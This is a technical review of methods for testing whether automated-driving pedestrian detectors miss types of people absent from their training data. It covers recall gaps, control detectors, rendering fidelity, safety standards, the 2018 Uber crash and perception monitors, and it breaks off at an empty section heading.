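Averages over groups do not identify which misses are suspicious. Hagn and Grau (2022), in *Validation of Pedestrian Detectors by Classification of Visual Detection Impairing Factors*, developed a method that does. They train a second, separate classifier to distinguish detectable pedestrians from undetectable ones, using only factors that impair visibility. Hagn lists these as the position and size of the box, the distance, the number of visible pixels, the degree of occlusion and the contrast with the background. The factors contain no direct information about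 whether the person is a child, sits in a wheelchair or wears a raincoat. The tester compares the classifier's output with the detector's:

| Classifier's output | Detector finds the person | Detector misses the person |
|---|---|---|
| detectable | as expected | possible gap in the training data |
| not detectable | better than expected | poor visibility explains the miss |

Suppose the detector misses a man who is bending to tie his shoe, 15 metres away, in full view and good light. The classifier rates him as detectable, which rules out poor visibility, so the detector may have missed him because of his pose.

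Using this method, Hagn and Grau found that CityPersons and EuroCity Persons are biased in pose, ethnicity and geographical location. Both datasets cover many cities, so recording in many places does not guarantee even coverage of people. A tester who looks only at overall recall would miss such a bias because it concerns few pedestrians.

Still, a disagreement between classifier and detector rules out only the factors on the list. The detector may have missed the man with the shoe because he is blurred or stands in front of a confusing background. To show that the training data caused the miss, the tester has to check how many people in that pose the data contain, and preferably retrain the detector with more of them. The method can also overlook a bias. If nearly all the children in the classifier's training data are small in the image and missed by the detector, the classifier will learn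 that people that small are undetectable, and it will look normal for the detector to miss them.

*Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance* (2024) uses a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to predict a detector's errors on pedestrians from information about each case. It then measures each factor's contribution with Shapley values, which divide a prediction among its inputs. The forest can account for factors that depend on each other, such as distance and size. A tester could add "seen or unseen" as another input. If its contribution stays large when occlusion and size are also inputs, novelty remains a plausible cause.

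### Changing only the pedestrian

Paired scenes, which differ only in the person, avoid the problem of unlisted factors. Gannamaneni, Houben and Akila used such pairs in *Semantic Concept Testing in Autonomous Driving* (2021) to examine whether a network does worse on pedestrians who are rare in its training data. They trained a network five times, from different random starts, to mark pedestrians pixel by pixel in 7,394 CARLA images. Then they placed each of 26 pedestrian assets, 20 adults and six children, at the same point 12 metres ahead of the car in five random orientations.

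IoU did not consistently rise with how common an asset was in training. One common adult asset had a high IoU, but a far rarer asset scored about as well. A child asset as common as that adult scored lower, perhaps because CARLA's children are only about half as tall as its adults and cover fewer pixels.

Rarity alone therefore does not predict failure. A rare asset may be easy to detect because it shares its build or clothing with common ones, so the network has trained on many similar examples. A developer who counts the people in the training data and orders more images of the rarest types may spend the budget on people the detector already finds, while it continues to miss a common type.

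The experiment is limited as evidence about unseen people because it measured overlap, not recall, and compared rare assets with common ones instead of leaving any out of training. Unfamiliar lighting greatly reduced performance. The network had trained only on daytime images, and at night its scores fell for every asset, though by very different amounts. The scores for children stayed below 5%.

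Where a person stands can also matter. In another experiment, the same asset scored lower when it stood more than about 6 metres to the right. Gannamaneni and colleagues suggest this happened because the asset was then on grass, while most pedestrians in the training images are on pavements and crossings. A tester who places an unseen asset by hand should therefore choose spots where people also appear in the training data. Otherwise, the test will measure the combined effect of an unfamiliar asset and an unfamiliar location.

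### Pedestrian type and weather

If the unseen pedestrians appear in fog more often than the seen ones, the tester cannot separate the two effects. Pathiraja, Liu and Senanayake (2024), in *Fairness in Autonomous Driving*, avoided this by using only one type of pedestrian and one weather setting in each CARLA run. They tested DETR, a transformer-based detector trained on the COCO photographs, and calculated its average recall over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. These are the largest differences they found between groups, in points:

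| Fog intensity | Between body sizes | Between women and men |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.5 | 4.7 |
| 25% | 7.9 | 2.7 |
| 50% | 5.1 | 2.4 |
| 75% | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| 100% | 5.0 | 2.3 |

The detector did worse on children than on adults, but the gap at 75% fog was only a third of the gap in clear air, presumably because the fog hid the adults too. Even when a test shows both groups in the same weather, the gap can be small because the detector misses many people in both. A gap measured in fog should therefore not be compared with one measured in clear air.

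Weather settings in a simulator also need checking. In CARLA, more cloud makes the sky darker but raises the general light level, so a "cloudy" run may be brighter than a clear one.

In the same study, Pathiraja and colleagues tested DETR on FACET, a set of photographs annotated for skin tone, and found that it was better at detecting people with lighter skin. When they kept only images in which everyone had the same skin tone, it did better on people with darker skin by every measure except its confidence in correct detections. They suspect that in mixed groups the detector's boxes and scores are unevenly distributed among the people. In CARLA, skin tone made little difference, although each tone had only one pedestrian model. A filter meant to remove a confounder can also change the mix of images in other ways, so the tester should check the result with a second method before reporting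 it.

### Training a control detector

Matching and swapping can rule out other explanations. Testing novelty itself requires a second detector, the control, which trains on the held-out type. If the control finds the people whom the first detector missed, their absence from training was the cause. The tester proceeds as follows:

1. Divide the people of the held-out type into two groups, one for training the control and one for the test, with nobody in both.
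2. Replace some of the first detector's training images with images of the first group, so that the total stays the same.
3. Train both detectors with the same design, pretrained weights and schedule, several times each from different random starts.
4. Set each detector's confidence threshold by the same rule on validation data, for instance at 0.1 false positives per image (FPPI).
5. Compare the two recall gaps. Recall on the held-out type alone is not enough, because the control may be better or worse on everybody.

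Suppose the control in the example finds 168 of the 200 test people, or 84%, and its size-corrected recall on seen people is still 85%. The corrected gap then falls from 6 points to 1. Of the original 12-point gap, size accounts for 6 points, absence from the training data accounts for 5, and 1 remains unexplained. If the control had found only 158 people, as the first detector did, the developer would do better to look at image resolution or annotation than to collect more images of such pedestrians.

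The gap may also remain because the control was trained on too few examples; ten wheelchair users, for instance, might not be enough. The tester can train controls with 10, 50 and 200 people of that type. If recall is still rising at 200, absence from training remains a possible cause of the gap. All these detectors start from the same pretrained weights, so the comparison measures only the effect of the driving data.

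This check is hard to run for rare types of people because it needs two groups of them. A control detector trained on children could show whether distance or unfamiliarity caused SMIRK's long-range misses of the simulated child, but the team would have needed a second child asset to train it.

### When the rendering is at fault

If the unseen pedestrians are synthetic, the detector may miss them because they do not look like real people. In *t-RAIN* (2023), a study of detection in bad weather, pedestrians in snow were the easiest to detect in real images and the hardest in computer-generated ones. The generated people looked out-of-distribution, which *t-RAIN* attributes to privacy safeguards in the image generator.

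The camera can also contribute to the drop, because real lenses leave artifacts that clean renderings lack. Hagn simulated these artifacts on synthetic training images and adjusted them to resemble those in real data. This improved a segmentation network's performance across synthetic and real images by more than 7%.

Cheng, Stöckel and Zhao (2024) point out in *Instance-Level Safety-Aware Fidelity of Synthetic Data and Its Calibration* that a network can give different outputs for two images that a person can hardly distinguish, so it is not enough for a synthetic image to look realistic. Similar pixels guarantee a similar output only if the difference is within the range that the network tolerates. They therefore define a synthetic image as faithful if the detector's output on it raises the same safety concerns as its output on some real image of the same scenario. For example, if the detector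 misses a nearby person in the real image, it should also miss that person in the synthetic one.

To measure this, the team took 90 KITTI images and made three synthetic versions of each. One copied the look of CARLA, and the other two came from an image generator guided by the edges or the depth of the original. They ran three detectors on all versions and compared the results object by object, ignoring objects that were very small. A mismatch is an object that the detector finds in one version and misses in the other. The team also tried different settings of contrast, brightness and sharpness. With the best settings, the numbers of mismatches were:

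| Detector | CARLA look | Guided by edges | Guided by depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 105 | 216 | 230 |
| Faster R-CNN | 215 | 475 | 592 |
| SSD300 | 105 | 107 | 240 |

The choice of generator mattered far more than the settings, which changed the count by less than a fifth in any row. The best settings also differed between detectors, so a simulator that suits one detector may give misleading results for another. Cheng and colleagues chose the settings on the same 90 images, without a separate test set, so the counts are probably somewhat too low. Their worked example is about cars, and fidelity may be worse for people.

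The comparison works only if both images have the same layout. When the team used DALL-E 3 to generate new images from written descriptions of the scenes, they could not control the number and position of the vehicles. So they compared overall miss rates for nearby objects instead, which is a weaker test because errors in opposite directions cancel out.

The tester can film pedestrians, rebuild them as digital assets in the same positions, and run the detector on both versions. Suppose it finds 95 of 100 real people and 90 of their copies, missing 8 copies of people it had found and finding 3 copies of people it had missed. Rendering then lowers recall by 5 percentage points but changes the result for 11 people.

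A loss of recall caused by rendering distorts the recall gap only if it differs between the groups. If rendering lowers recall by 5 points for both ordinary adults and wheelchair users, the gap is unchanged. If it lowers recall by 12 points for wheelchair users instead, perhaps because thin spokes are hard to reconstruct, then 7 points of the gap come from the rendering. To measure this, the tester needs real recordings of at least some wheelchair users, even if the rest of the test takes place in a simulator.

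## What a recall gap shows about safety

A tester who knows the size and cause of a recall gap still has to explain what it means for people on the road, and there are two common readings. On the robustness reading, a small gap is evidence that the detector has learned what people look like in general, so it will also find people whom nobody tested. On the hidden-gap reading, even a small gap may come from a group of people whom the detector rarely finds. A fall in recall from 99% to 98.6% is compatible with both readings.

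### The premises behind each reading

A small recall gap indicates robustness only if the test pedestrians resemble the people the vehicle will meet, the uncertainty interval around the gap excludes a serious drop, and the remaining misses are spread across many people rather than concentrated on a few. Recall on seen pedestrians must also be high, because a detector that finds 70% of both seen and unseen pedestrians has no gap but still misses 30% of each group.

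The premise about resemblance is the weakest, because testers use the people they can get. In ADAC's night test, all six cars stopped for an adult in a warning vest, but nearly all failed with reflective work clothing. A tester who treated "people in reflective clothing" as one appearance type and sampled only vests would have wrongly cleared the whole type.

The hidden-gap reading also needs evidence that the gap is not due to chance or to a difference in distance or light, that the missed people were close enough for the car to need to react, and that nothing else in the vehicle would have detected them in time. SMIRK's detector missed the simulated child in many frames, but in nearly all of those frames the child was more than 80 metres away, where a miss does little harm.

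The two claims also need different amounts of evidence. A finite test cannot prove that a detector is robust, because robustness covers everyone, including types of people no one thought to test. But twenty wheelchair users whom the detector repeatedly misses at close range would be enough to show that a hidden group exists.

### How an average hides a group

Suppose that 1% of pedestrians belong to an unseen type, that the detector finds 60% of them, and that it finds 99% of everyone else. Among 10,000 pedestrians, the numbers are:

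| | Unseen type | Everyone else | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |
| Recall | 60% | 99% | 98.6% |
| Missed | 40 | 99 | 139 |

The unseen type makes up 1% of pedestrians, and recall for it is 39 points lower than for everyone else, so including it lowers overall recall by only 0.4 points (0.01 × 39). A group this rare has little effect on average recall, however badly the detector handles it. Yet it accounts for 29% of all misses, and each person in it is 40 times as likely to be missed as any other pedestrian.

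Improving the detector can make the imbalance worse. If recall on everyone else rises to 99.9%, overall recall rises to 99.5%, but people of the unseen type are no safer and now account for 80% of the misses.

A random sample is also a poor way to discover such a group. In a test on 300 randomly chosen pedestrians, there is a 30% chance that the detector misses nobody of the unseen type, so the problem would go unnoticed. This includes a 5% chance that the sample contains nobody of that type. Getting 20 people of the type by chance would require recording about 2,000 pedestrians. It is much cheaper to recruit the 20 deliberately, report their recall separately and weight them down to their true share when calculating an average.

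*Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, by four engineers at Bosch, traces the problem to a difference between machine learning and safety engineering. Standard training and evaluation give every example the same weight, whereas safety engineers define risk as exposure (how often something happens) times severity (how bad it is). A rare event with severe consequences can matter as much as a frequent, mild one. The engineers also point out that not every rare case is difficult for a network, even if the training data contain nothing like it, so testers have reason to check rare cases but can't assume the network will fail on them.

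### From a missed frame to a collision

A car has many chances to detect each person, so one missed frame rarely matters. In the earlier stopped-car example, a crash follows only after 14 misses in a row. If the detector has 60% recall on the unseen type and its misses are independent from frame to frame, the probability of missing the same person in 14 given frames is 0.4¹⁴, or about 3 in a million.

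Now suppose the detector always finds 60% of these people and never finds the other 40% because of something about their appearance. Recall is still 60%, but the car fails to detect the person in 40% of encounters rather than 3 in a million. Repeated looks help only if misses are independent, and misses caused by someone's clothes or wheelchair aren't independent.

Real cases lie in between. As the car approaches, the person appears larger in the image, turns and passes in front of different backgrounds, so a detector that misses a man with a walker at 40 metres may find him at 15. A car travelling at 50 km/h on a slippery road needs 45 metres to stop, so detecting him at 15 metres is too late. A tester can separate harmless misses from dangerous ones by reporting, for each person, the distance at which detection first becomes stable and the longest run of misses after that.

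Ignoring the order of misses can also make a system look far more dangerous than it is. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* gives an example safety case for detecting stopped cars, assuming one stopped car every 500 metres and a speed of 40 km/h. It estimates that the detector makes a hazardous miss in about 23% of the relevant frames. As a precaution, it counts every such miss as a crash, which gives an upper bound of 5.1 crashes per 10,000 frames. At ten frames a second, that would be about one crash every three minutes, which is too loose a bound to help decide whether the car is safe. A realistic figure lies between this bound and the figure obtained by multiplying miss rates as if misses were independent, and only recordings of whole encounters can narrow that range.

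Tracking software can bridge short gaps between detections. This helps with what the Bosch engineers call brittleness, in which tiny changes between frames make a detection appear and disappear. It doesn't help if the detector has never found the person, because the tracker has no earlier detection to continue from.

### Other sensors and generic obstacles

Radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, do not depend on colours or contrast, so they may detect someone whom a camera misses because of their clothes. How much they help depends on how often they miss the same people as the camera. In a million encounters, 10,000 would involve the unseen type, and in the worst case described above the camera would never detect 4,000 of them. If a lidar detector finds 95% of those 4,000, 200 people remain undetected, but if it finds half, 2,000 do.

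Different sensors could plausibly miss the same person. A parked van can hide a child from all of them at once. Many lidar detectors are also neural networks, and their training data may lack the same types of people. In Bhowmick and colleagues' tests, a lidar detector lost up to 26 points when moved to an unfamiliar dataset. Before two sensors' miss rates are multiplied in a safety case, someone has to test both on the same group of people neither was trained on and count how many both miss.

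A system can also avoid the need to recognise people by treating anything solid in its path as an obstacle. In *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) describe a mobile factory robot that compares its braking distance with the distance to whatever its laser detects, and stops if there is too little room. This rule does not depend on what a person looks like. But Ferreira and colleagues consider it too conservative for cars, because a car should stop for a pedestrian but may only need to slow down a little for a moving vehicle, and a simple distance signal cannot distinguish between them.

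The car also has to predict where an obstacle will go, and that prediction often depends on how the software classifies the obstacle. A crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows what can go wrong. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated test vehicle run by Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. The road was dry and had street lighting, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB) investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

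The vehicle combined radar, lidar and a camera (WNYC, *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*, 2019). The NTSB found that the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash, but "never accurately classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path" (Bus & Motorcoach News, *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle*). At 64 km/h, roughly the vehicle's speed just before the crash, a car covers 100 metres in 5.6 seconds, which is more than enough to stop, even on a slippery road.

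The software repeatedly reclassified the pedestrian instead of braking. Streetsblog USA (2019) lists the labels as vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and quotes the NTSB's finding that the changes left the system unable to predict her path correctly. *Blind Spot*, a summary of the investigation, explains that each new label reset the tracking, so the software did not detect that she was moving into the car's path. With 1.5 seconds left before impact, it planned to steer around her as if she were standing still. Moments later, the lidar identified her as a moving bicycle on a collision course, and the software dropped that plan.

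The vehicle's recall on this pedestrian was zero under the usual matching rule, because it never labelled her a pedestrian. Recall was close to 100% under a rule that accepts any detected object, whatever its label. Neither number describes what happened, so a tester who wants recall to predict braking should also record how often the label changes and whether the predicted path is roughly right.

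The NTSB found that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", which is a flaw in the specification. These findings don't show whether Uber had trained the system on people pushing bicycles, so the crash can't be attributed simply to training data. Uber had also disabled the system's emergency braking because it behaved erratically, and the safety driver was watching a video, as Fortune (2019) reports. Uber told investigators that its revised software would have identified Herzberg correctly and started braking more than four seconds before impact. If so, better perception and planning could have prevented the crash with the same sensors.

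### What the safety standards require

ISO 21448, the SOTIF standard, describes a chain of causes, which for an unseen pedestrian could run as follows:

1. The training data contain no wheelchair users, so the network generalises poorly to them. The standard calls this weakness a functional insufficiency.
2. A wheelchair user crosses the road. This is the triggering condition, the circumstance that activates the weakness.
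3. The detector draws no box, which is an output insufficiency.
4. The car does not brake, which is hazardous behaviour.

A missed detection does not always lead to a collision, because a generic obstacle function may still stop the car. A recall test covers only the first three steps of the chain, so it can show that the detector has a weakness but not how often that weakness leads to a collision.

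SOTIF also sorts driving scenarios into four areas, which Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*, summarise. The pedestrians in this table are examples of how the areas apply to a detector:

| | Known to the developers | Unknown to the developers |
|---|---|---|
| Not hazardous | Adults in everyday clothes, whom the detector finds reliably | People in an unusual costume that nobody tested but that causes no trouble |
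| Hazardous | Road workers in reflective clothing, after a test has shown that the car misses them | People of a type that nobody thought of and that the detector misses |

The aim is to reduce the risk from both hazardous areas. A test on a held-out type can turn an unknown hazard into a known one, which developers can then fix or avoid. It cannot measure the unknown area directly, because someone had to think of the type to hold it out. At best, handling nine out of ten held-out types well suggests that a detector may also handle most types that nobody thought of. But testers do not choose types at random, and they are likely to overlook the strangest ones.

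The standard accepts that some unknown hazards will remain. It requires developers to show that the residual risk (the risk left after all safety measures) is acceptable, and to monitor vehicles in use for new hazards. A fleet may encounter thousands of pedestrians for each one in a test set, so monitoring can reveal rare types of pedestrian that no test set contained. But the monitoring has to include some way of noticing misses, such as recording when a driver brakes for a person the detector did not report.

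If an AI system meets its safety requirements for only some of the possible inputs, ISO/PAS 8800, the standard on artificial intelligence in road vehicles, requires its developers to identify those inputs and report them to the people who develop the rest of the vehicle. A supplier whose detector finds standing adults but not people on the ground therefore can't report only its average recall. The carmaker has to know about this failure because it may be able to add another sensor or restrict where the car drives itself.

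The Bosch engineers fill in where such weaknesses come from. They list fourteen safety concerns about neural networks, in four groups:

| Source | Concerns | Example of the effect on a recall test |
|---|---|---|
| The open world | Nobody can specify the driving environment fully; data do not cover it; it changes over time | Electric scooters appear after the test, so the result becomes outdated |
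| Data preparation | Leakage between data sets; poor labels; biased data; development data that differ from the road | Leaked people make the gap look too small |
| The network | Side effects of design choices; unreliable uncertainty estimates; brittleness; reasoning that people cannot follow | Testers can observe a miss but often cannot explain it |
| Evaluation | Mismatch between intended, specified and learned behaviour; metrics that ignore safety; unknown output in rare cases | Two networks with equal recall miss different people |

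The list comes from discussions among safety experts, not from counts of failures, so it cannot show which concern causes the most harm. It is useful as a check on overconfidence. A small recall gap on held-out people is evidence about coverage, bias and rare cases, but it does not show whether the detector finds the same person consistently from frame to frame or how well it will detect people wearing next year's fashions. As the entry about equal recall implies, a retrained network can have the same recall as before but different weaknesses, so the old test results no longer describe it.

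### Does a target met in one condition hold in another?

Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, developed a statistical test of whether a detector that meets its target in clear weather also meets it in rain, at a greater distance or on another dataset. They worked with lidar and cars, and their target limits wrong detections rather than misses, but the same logic applies to recall on pedestrians.

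Each of their detectors combines four networks. It produces a detection only if at least three of the four box the same object, and it calculates how uncertain the networks are, either from how much their boxes disagree or from how low their confidence is. Detections above an uncertainty threshold do not reach the software that plans the car's path. The test works like this:

1. The safety engineer sets a limit on the average share of wrong detections among those the system accepts, for example 1%, and an error probability, here 5%.
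2. On data from one condition, such as clear weather, the tester selects a threshold that keeps the share within the limit with a statistical guarantee.
3. The tester applies the same threshold to data from another condition, such as rain, and calculates a 95% interval for the share of wrong detections there.
4. If the whole interval is within the limit, the target is "applicable" in rain. If the whole interval is above the limit, it is "not applicable". If the limit falls inside the interval, the verdict is "not determined".

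The third verdict matters most in practice because it keeps a lack of evidence from being mistaken for a good result. If no threshold meets the limit in the second step, the tester has no threshold to transfer and has to collect more data or ask for a different limit.

Patel and Jung ran 240 such transfers on KITTI and nuScenes, another large driving dataset. When they treated every frame as independent, 168 transfers had a definite verdict. They argue that because frames within a recording are dependent, each continuous recording should count only once. When they counted this way, only 5 transfers had a definite verdict. All five were "applicable" at a loose limit of 10%, which the team had included only for exploration.

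The datasets were too small. By the zero-failure formula, a limit of 1% requires at least 299 independent recordings to select a threshold and another 368 to test it, even if none contains a wrong detection. The nuScenes validation set has 150 recordings and KITTI's has 45. These are among the best-known datasets in the field, so a reader who sees a published claim that a detector meets a strict target in rain has reason to check how many separate recordings support it.

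The results by frame are weaker evidence, but they show how a target can be missed when conditions change. Thresholds chosen to meet the 10% limit at close range often failed to meet it at long range, and those chosen in clear weather often failed in rain. In one rain transfer, the average share of wrong detections rose from 9% to 17%. The area under the ROC curve, a common measure of how well the uncertainty values separate right from wrong detections, did not reveal this failure and even rose slightly, from 0.844 to 0.856.

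Even where a transferred threshold met the 1% limit, it let through at most 29% of the correct detections. A system that reports almost nothing makes few false alarms, but it also fails to report most of the cars to the planner. Patel and Jung therefore call for a second target, a minimum share of the objects present that must be reported to the planner. This is the target that matters for a recall gap, and they did not test it.

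A pedestrian tester can apply the same verdicts to misses. Suppose the target is to miss at most 3% of an unseen type, and each person counts once:

| People tested | Missed | 95% interval for the miss rate | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0% to 16.8% | not determined |
| 150 | 0 | 0% to 2.4% | target met |
| 150 | 3 | 0.4% to 5.7% | not determined |
| 100 | 12 | 6.4% to 20.0% | target not met |

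The detector that finds all 20 people has perfect recall in the test, but 20 people are too few to distinguish it from one that misses every tenth person. (The upper limit on the miss rate is higher than the 13.9% given earlier because this interval allows for errors in both directions.) Even with no misses, a test needs at least 122 people to show that a detector meets the target. A safety case that relies on results for ten types of people needs more people of each type, because each result could be wrong. Dividing the error probability by ten, as Patel and Jung recommend, raises the minimum to 197 people of each type.

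Few projects will find that many wheelchair users. Testing each type separately is still useful, because a detector that meets the limit for every type also meets it for any mixture of those types. The carmaker therefore does not need to know what share of pedestrians in a given city use wheelchairs.

### Can a monitor catch what the detector misses?

If testing can't cover everyone, a carmaker might add a monitor that flags unfamiliar inputs while the car drives. Such a monitor seems well suited to unknown hazards because the carmaker doesn't have to identify in advance which people are hard to detect.

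Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2024) measured the downside of this protection in *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets*. They used three networks trained on Cityscapes to label every pixel of a street image, for instance as road, car or person. For each class, they collected the networks' outputs on correctly labelled training pixels. Their monitor measures how far a new pixel's output is from the typical outputs for its class and rejects the pixel if the distance exceeds a chosen threshold. It uses the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how the outputs vary.

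The team then asked how many pixels would be left if the monitor had to hold the error, defined as one minus the intersection over union (IoU), to 15%. The ranges cover the three networks:

| Test images | Pixels left |
|---|---|
| Cityscapes, new cities in validation set | 98% to 99% |
| KITTI-360 (Karlsruhe), validation set | 46% to 93% |
| A2D2 (southern Germany) | 0.01% to 43% |
| BDD100K, United States | 0.06% to 0.6% |
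| BDD100K, Israel | 0.01% to 0.2% |

On familiar kinds of images, the monitor has almost no downside, but there are few errors to catch. On American streets, it meets the error limit only by rejecting nearly the whole image. A car with that monitor would constantly have to stop or hand over control. These figures are a best case, since the team tried thresholds on each image separately, which a moving car can't do. In several tests, stricter thresholds raised one network's error because the monitor removed more correct pixels than wrong ones.

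The table shows why an alarm rate measured on familiar streets doesn't predict the alarm rate in a new country. It doesn't measure how well the monitor protects pedestrians, because the error covers 19 classes and the datasets differ in camera angle and labelling rules as well as in location.

*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* includes a comparison closer to a safety decision. Its monitors predict from weather, type of street, time of day and image quality whether the detector will miss a stopped car ahead. The baseline is a monitor that raises alarms at random. These are the results for hazardous misses, as shares of all images:

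| Monitor | Hazardous misses caught | Hazardous misses left | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random alarms | 0.15% | 0.23% | 43% |
| Neural network | 0.48% | 0.09% | 77% |
| Fuzzy rules, the paper's own method | 0% | 0.50% | 3% |

The neural network caught most of the hazardous misses, but only by raising a false alarm in three out of four images. The fuzzy rules rarely interrupted the drive but caught none of the hazardous misses. According to the abstract, they increased safety more than the other monitors did, but this table does not support that. The comparison uses only about ten hazardous misses, so the ranking could easily change with more data. None of these monitors has information about a pedestrian's appearance, so they could flag a dark or blurred street, but not a clear one where the pedestrian is unlike those in the training data.

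False alarms are a particular problem for rare groups. In the earlier example of a million encounters, the camera never detects 4,000 people. A monitor that raises an alarm for half of them and for only 5% of the other encounters would catch 2,000 misses and raise about 50,000 false alarms. That is about 25 unnecessary interventions for each useful one, so drivers or engineers may well turn the monitor off.

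A confident miss is even harder to catch, because there is no box for a monitor to check. Monitoring every pixel solves only part of this problem. Suppose a network labels a person in a grey raincoat as part of the wall behind them, with full confidence. Henriksson and colleagues' method compares the network's output with its usual output for walls. The two are nearly identical, so the monitor accepts the label. Even if the raincoat is unlike anything in the training data, the monitor can't detect this, because the network has already discarded the evidence that was in the image.

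A monitor that compares the image itself, or the network's internal features, with the training data has a better chance, but it can raise false alarms over harmless novelty such as the carnival costume. Ferreira and colleagues therefore recommend judging monitors by how well they catch wrong outputs. For pedestrians, this means running the monitor on the held-out people and counting how many of the detector's misses trigger an alarm in time to brake. The test should also count the correct detections that the monitor discards, since SMIRK's safety cage discarded thousands of correct detections of a construction worker.

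Monitors are most useful for conditions that affect the whole image, such as fog or a dirty lens, because alarms are often correct in these conditions and slowing down is a sensible response. For a person unlike those in the training data on an ordinary street, a second kind of sensor that detects obstacles without having to classify them is likely to help more, if the car brakes for what the sensor detects.

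### From result to claim

In the table below, the limit, set before the test, is the largest recall gap the safety case allows. The interval is the 95% interval of the gap, calculated from people rather than frames. The claims apply only to the tested detector, threshold and driving conditions.

| Gap | Interval | Affected group | Permissible claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Narrow, entirely below the limit | Random sample of the people the vehicle will meet | The average gap is within the limit. No claim about any single type. |
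| Small | Narrow, entirely below the limit | One named type | The gap is within the limit for this type. No claim about other types. |
| Small or zero | Wide, includes the limit | Any | Not determined. Test more people before claiming robustness. |
| Small | Narrow, but a few people account for most misses | Possibly a type nobody has named | The average is within the limit, but a hidden group is possible. Find out what these people have in common. |
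| Small, with low recall on both sides | Any | Everyone | The detector treats seen and unseen people alike. It is not good enough for either. |
| Large | Narrow, entirely above the limit | One named type, within stopping distance | The detector does not meet the limit for this type. Treat the type as a known hazard and inform the carmaker. |
| Large | Narrow, entirely above the limit | People beyond stopping distance only | Recall falls at long range. Claim nothing about collisions until a test of whole encounters shows when the car detects them. |
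| Large | Wide, includes the limit | Any | Not determined. Treat the type as unverified, and do not describe the gap as proven or dismiss it as noise. |

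## Retraining on the missed pedestrians and testing again

If a control detector shows that missing training data caused a recall gap, the obvious remedy is to add images of the missed pedestrians and retrain. Recall on those pedestrians then usually rises, often to nearly 100%. But because the detector has now been trained on them, the new result is weak evidence that it will detect a wheelchair user who was not in its training data.

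### A learned type or memorised people

A retrained detector may find a wheelchair user because it has learned what wheelchair users have in common, or because it has memorised one person's jacket and chair. To tell which, the tester has to set aside other wheelchair users before retraining and test the detector on them afterwards. Testing on a second type of pedestrian, also left out of training, shows whether the improvement extends beyond wheelchair users.

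Suppose a detector finds 24 of 40 wheelchair users, and the developers add all 40 to the training data. The tester has kept back 40 other wheelchair users and 40 people with walkers. These are three possible results:

| Group of 40 | Found before | Found after: memorised | Found after: learned the type | Found after: learned more than the type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheelchair users now in training | 24 | 39 | 39 | 39 |
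| Other wheelchair users | 24 | 25 | 36 | 36 |
| People with walkers | 26 | 26 | 27 | 34 |

The first row is the same in all three cases, so a tester who reruns only the original set cannot tell them apart. The numbers in the last column look best, but they could also come from a detector that now draws boxes around more things, whether or not they are pedestrians. The tester should therefore reset the threshold by the original rule, as for a control detector, and also check the false positives per image.

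The two groups of wheelchair users must also differ in their equipment and surroundings, or the detector can do well on the second group just by recognising the chairs. Similarly, if a carmaker releases a software update in response to ADAC's results, the retest must use different work clothes and school bags from the ones ADAC used.

### Turning failures into new training events

Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, made retraining and retesting into a repeated cycle. They worked with whole driving models, not detectors. AutoVLA and ReCogDrive are vision-language-action models, which build on networks trained on images and text and plan a path from camera images. LAW plans a path without a language component. The task is to avoid a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked vehicle. Each round works as follows:

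1. Software inserts a parked vehicle and a pedestrian into a 3D reconstruction of a real street, timed so that the pedestrian becomes visible 1.1 to 2 seconds before a collision.
2. It also renders the scene without the pedestrian, so that the model does not learn to stop for every parked vehicle.
3. A rule-based driver produces a safe path for both versions, and the model trains on these paths together with ordinary driving data.
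4. The team tests the model on 200 fixed development events, grouped by how much warning time the pedestrian leaves.
5. Groups with more failures get a larger share of the 400 new events in the next round. (The first round has 500 events, spread evenly.)

The final test uses another 200 events that play no part in these decisions. The table gives the percentage of moments around the pedestrian's appearance at which the planned path avoids a collision:

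| Model | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 26.1 | 39.6 | 51.9 | 54.4 | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| ReCogDrive | 39.0 | 66.7 | 70.8 | 75.1 | 74.6 | 76.5 |
| LAW | 96.7 | 78.6 | 78.5 | 79.6 | 79.5 | 79.1 |

LAW's high starting score is misleading because the untrained version barely moved. The other two models made most of their gains in the first two rounds. From the third round on, the 95% intervals overlap, so the later gains may be due to chance. With the same amount of training, ReCogDrive reached 75.1% when new events targeted the failures and 69.1% when every group got an equal share.

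The gains are weak evidence that the models became better at recognising pedestrians. AutoVLA and ReCogDrive mainly learned to slow down before reaching the parked vehicle, when no pedestrian was visible yet. The share of events in which they braked harder once the pedestrian appeared rose only from 9% to 11.5% for AutoVLA and from 4.5% to 18.5% for ReCogDrive. The team also froze the network that extracts image features in both models, so retraining could not change it.

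Better plans did not always lead to better driving, either. When AutoVLA drove continuously in the simulator, its collision rate with pedestrians rose from 36% to 75% after the five rounds. Two further rounds of training on its own simulated drives lowered it to 12%. On a test track, a van running ReCogDrive passed a child-sized dummy safely in one of five runs before the five rounds and in four of five after them. If training made no difference, a split at least that uneven would still occur in about 20% of such tests.

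### What eight child models can show

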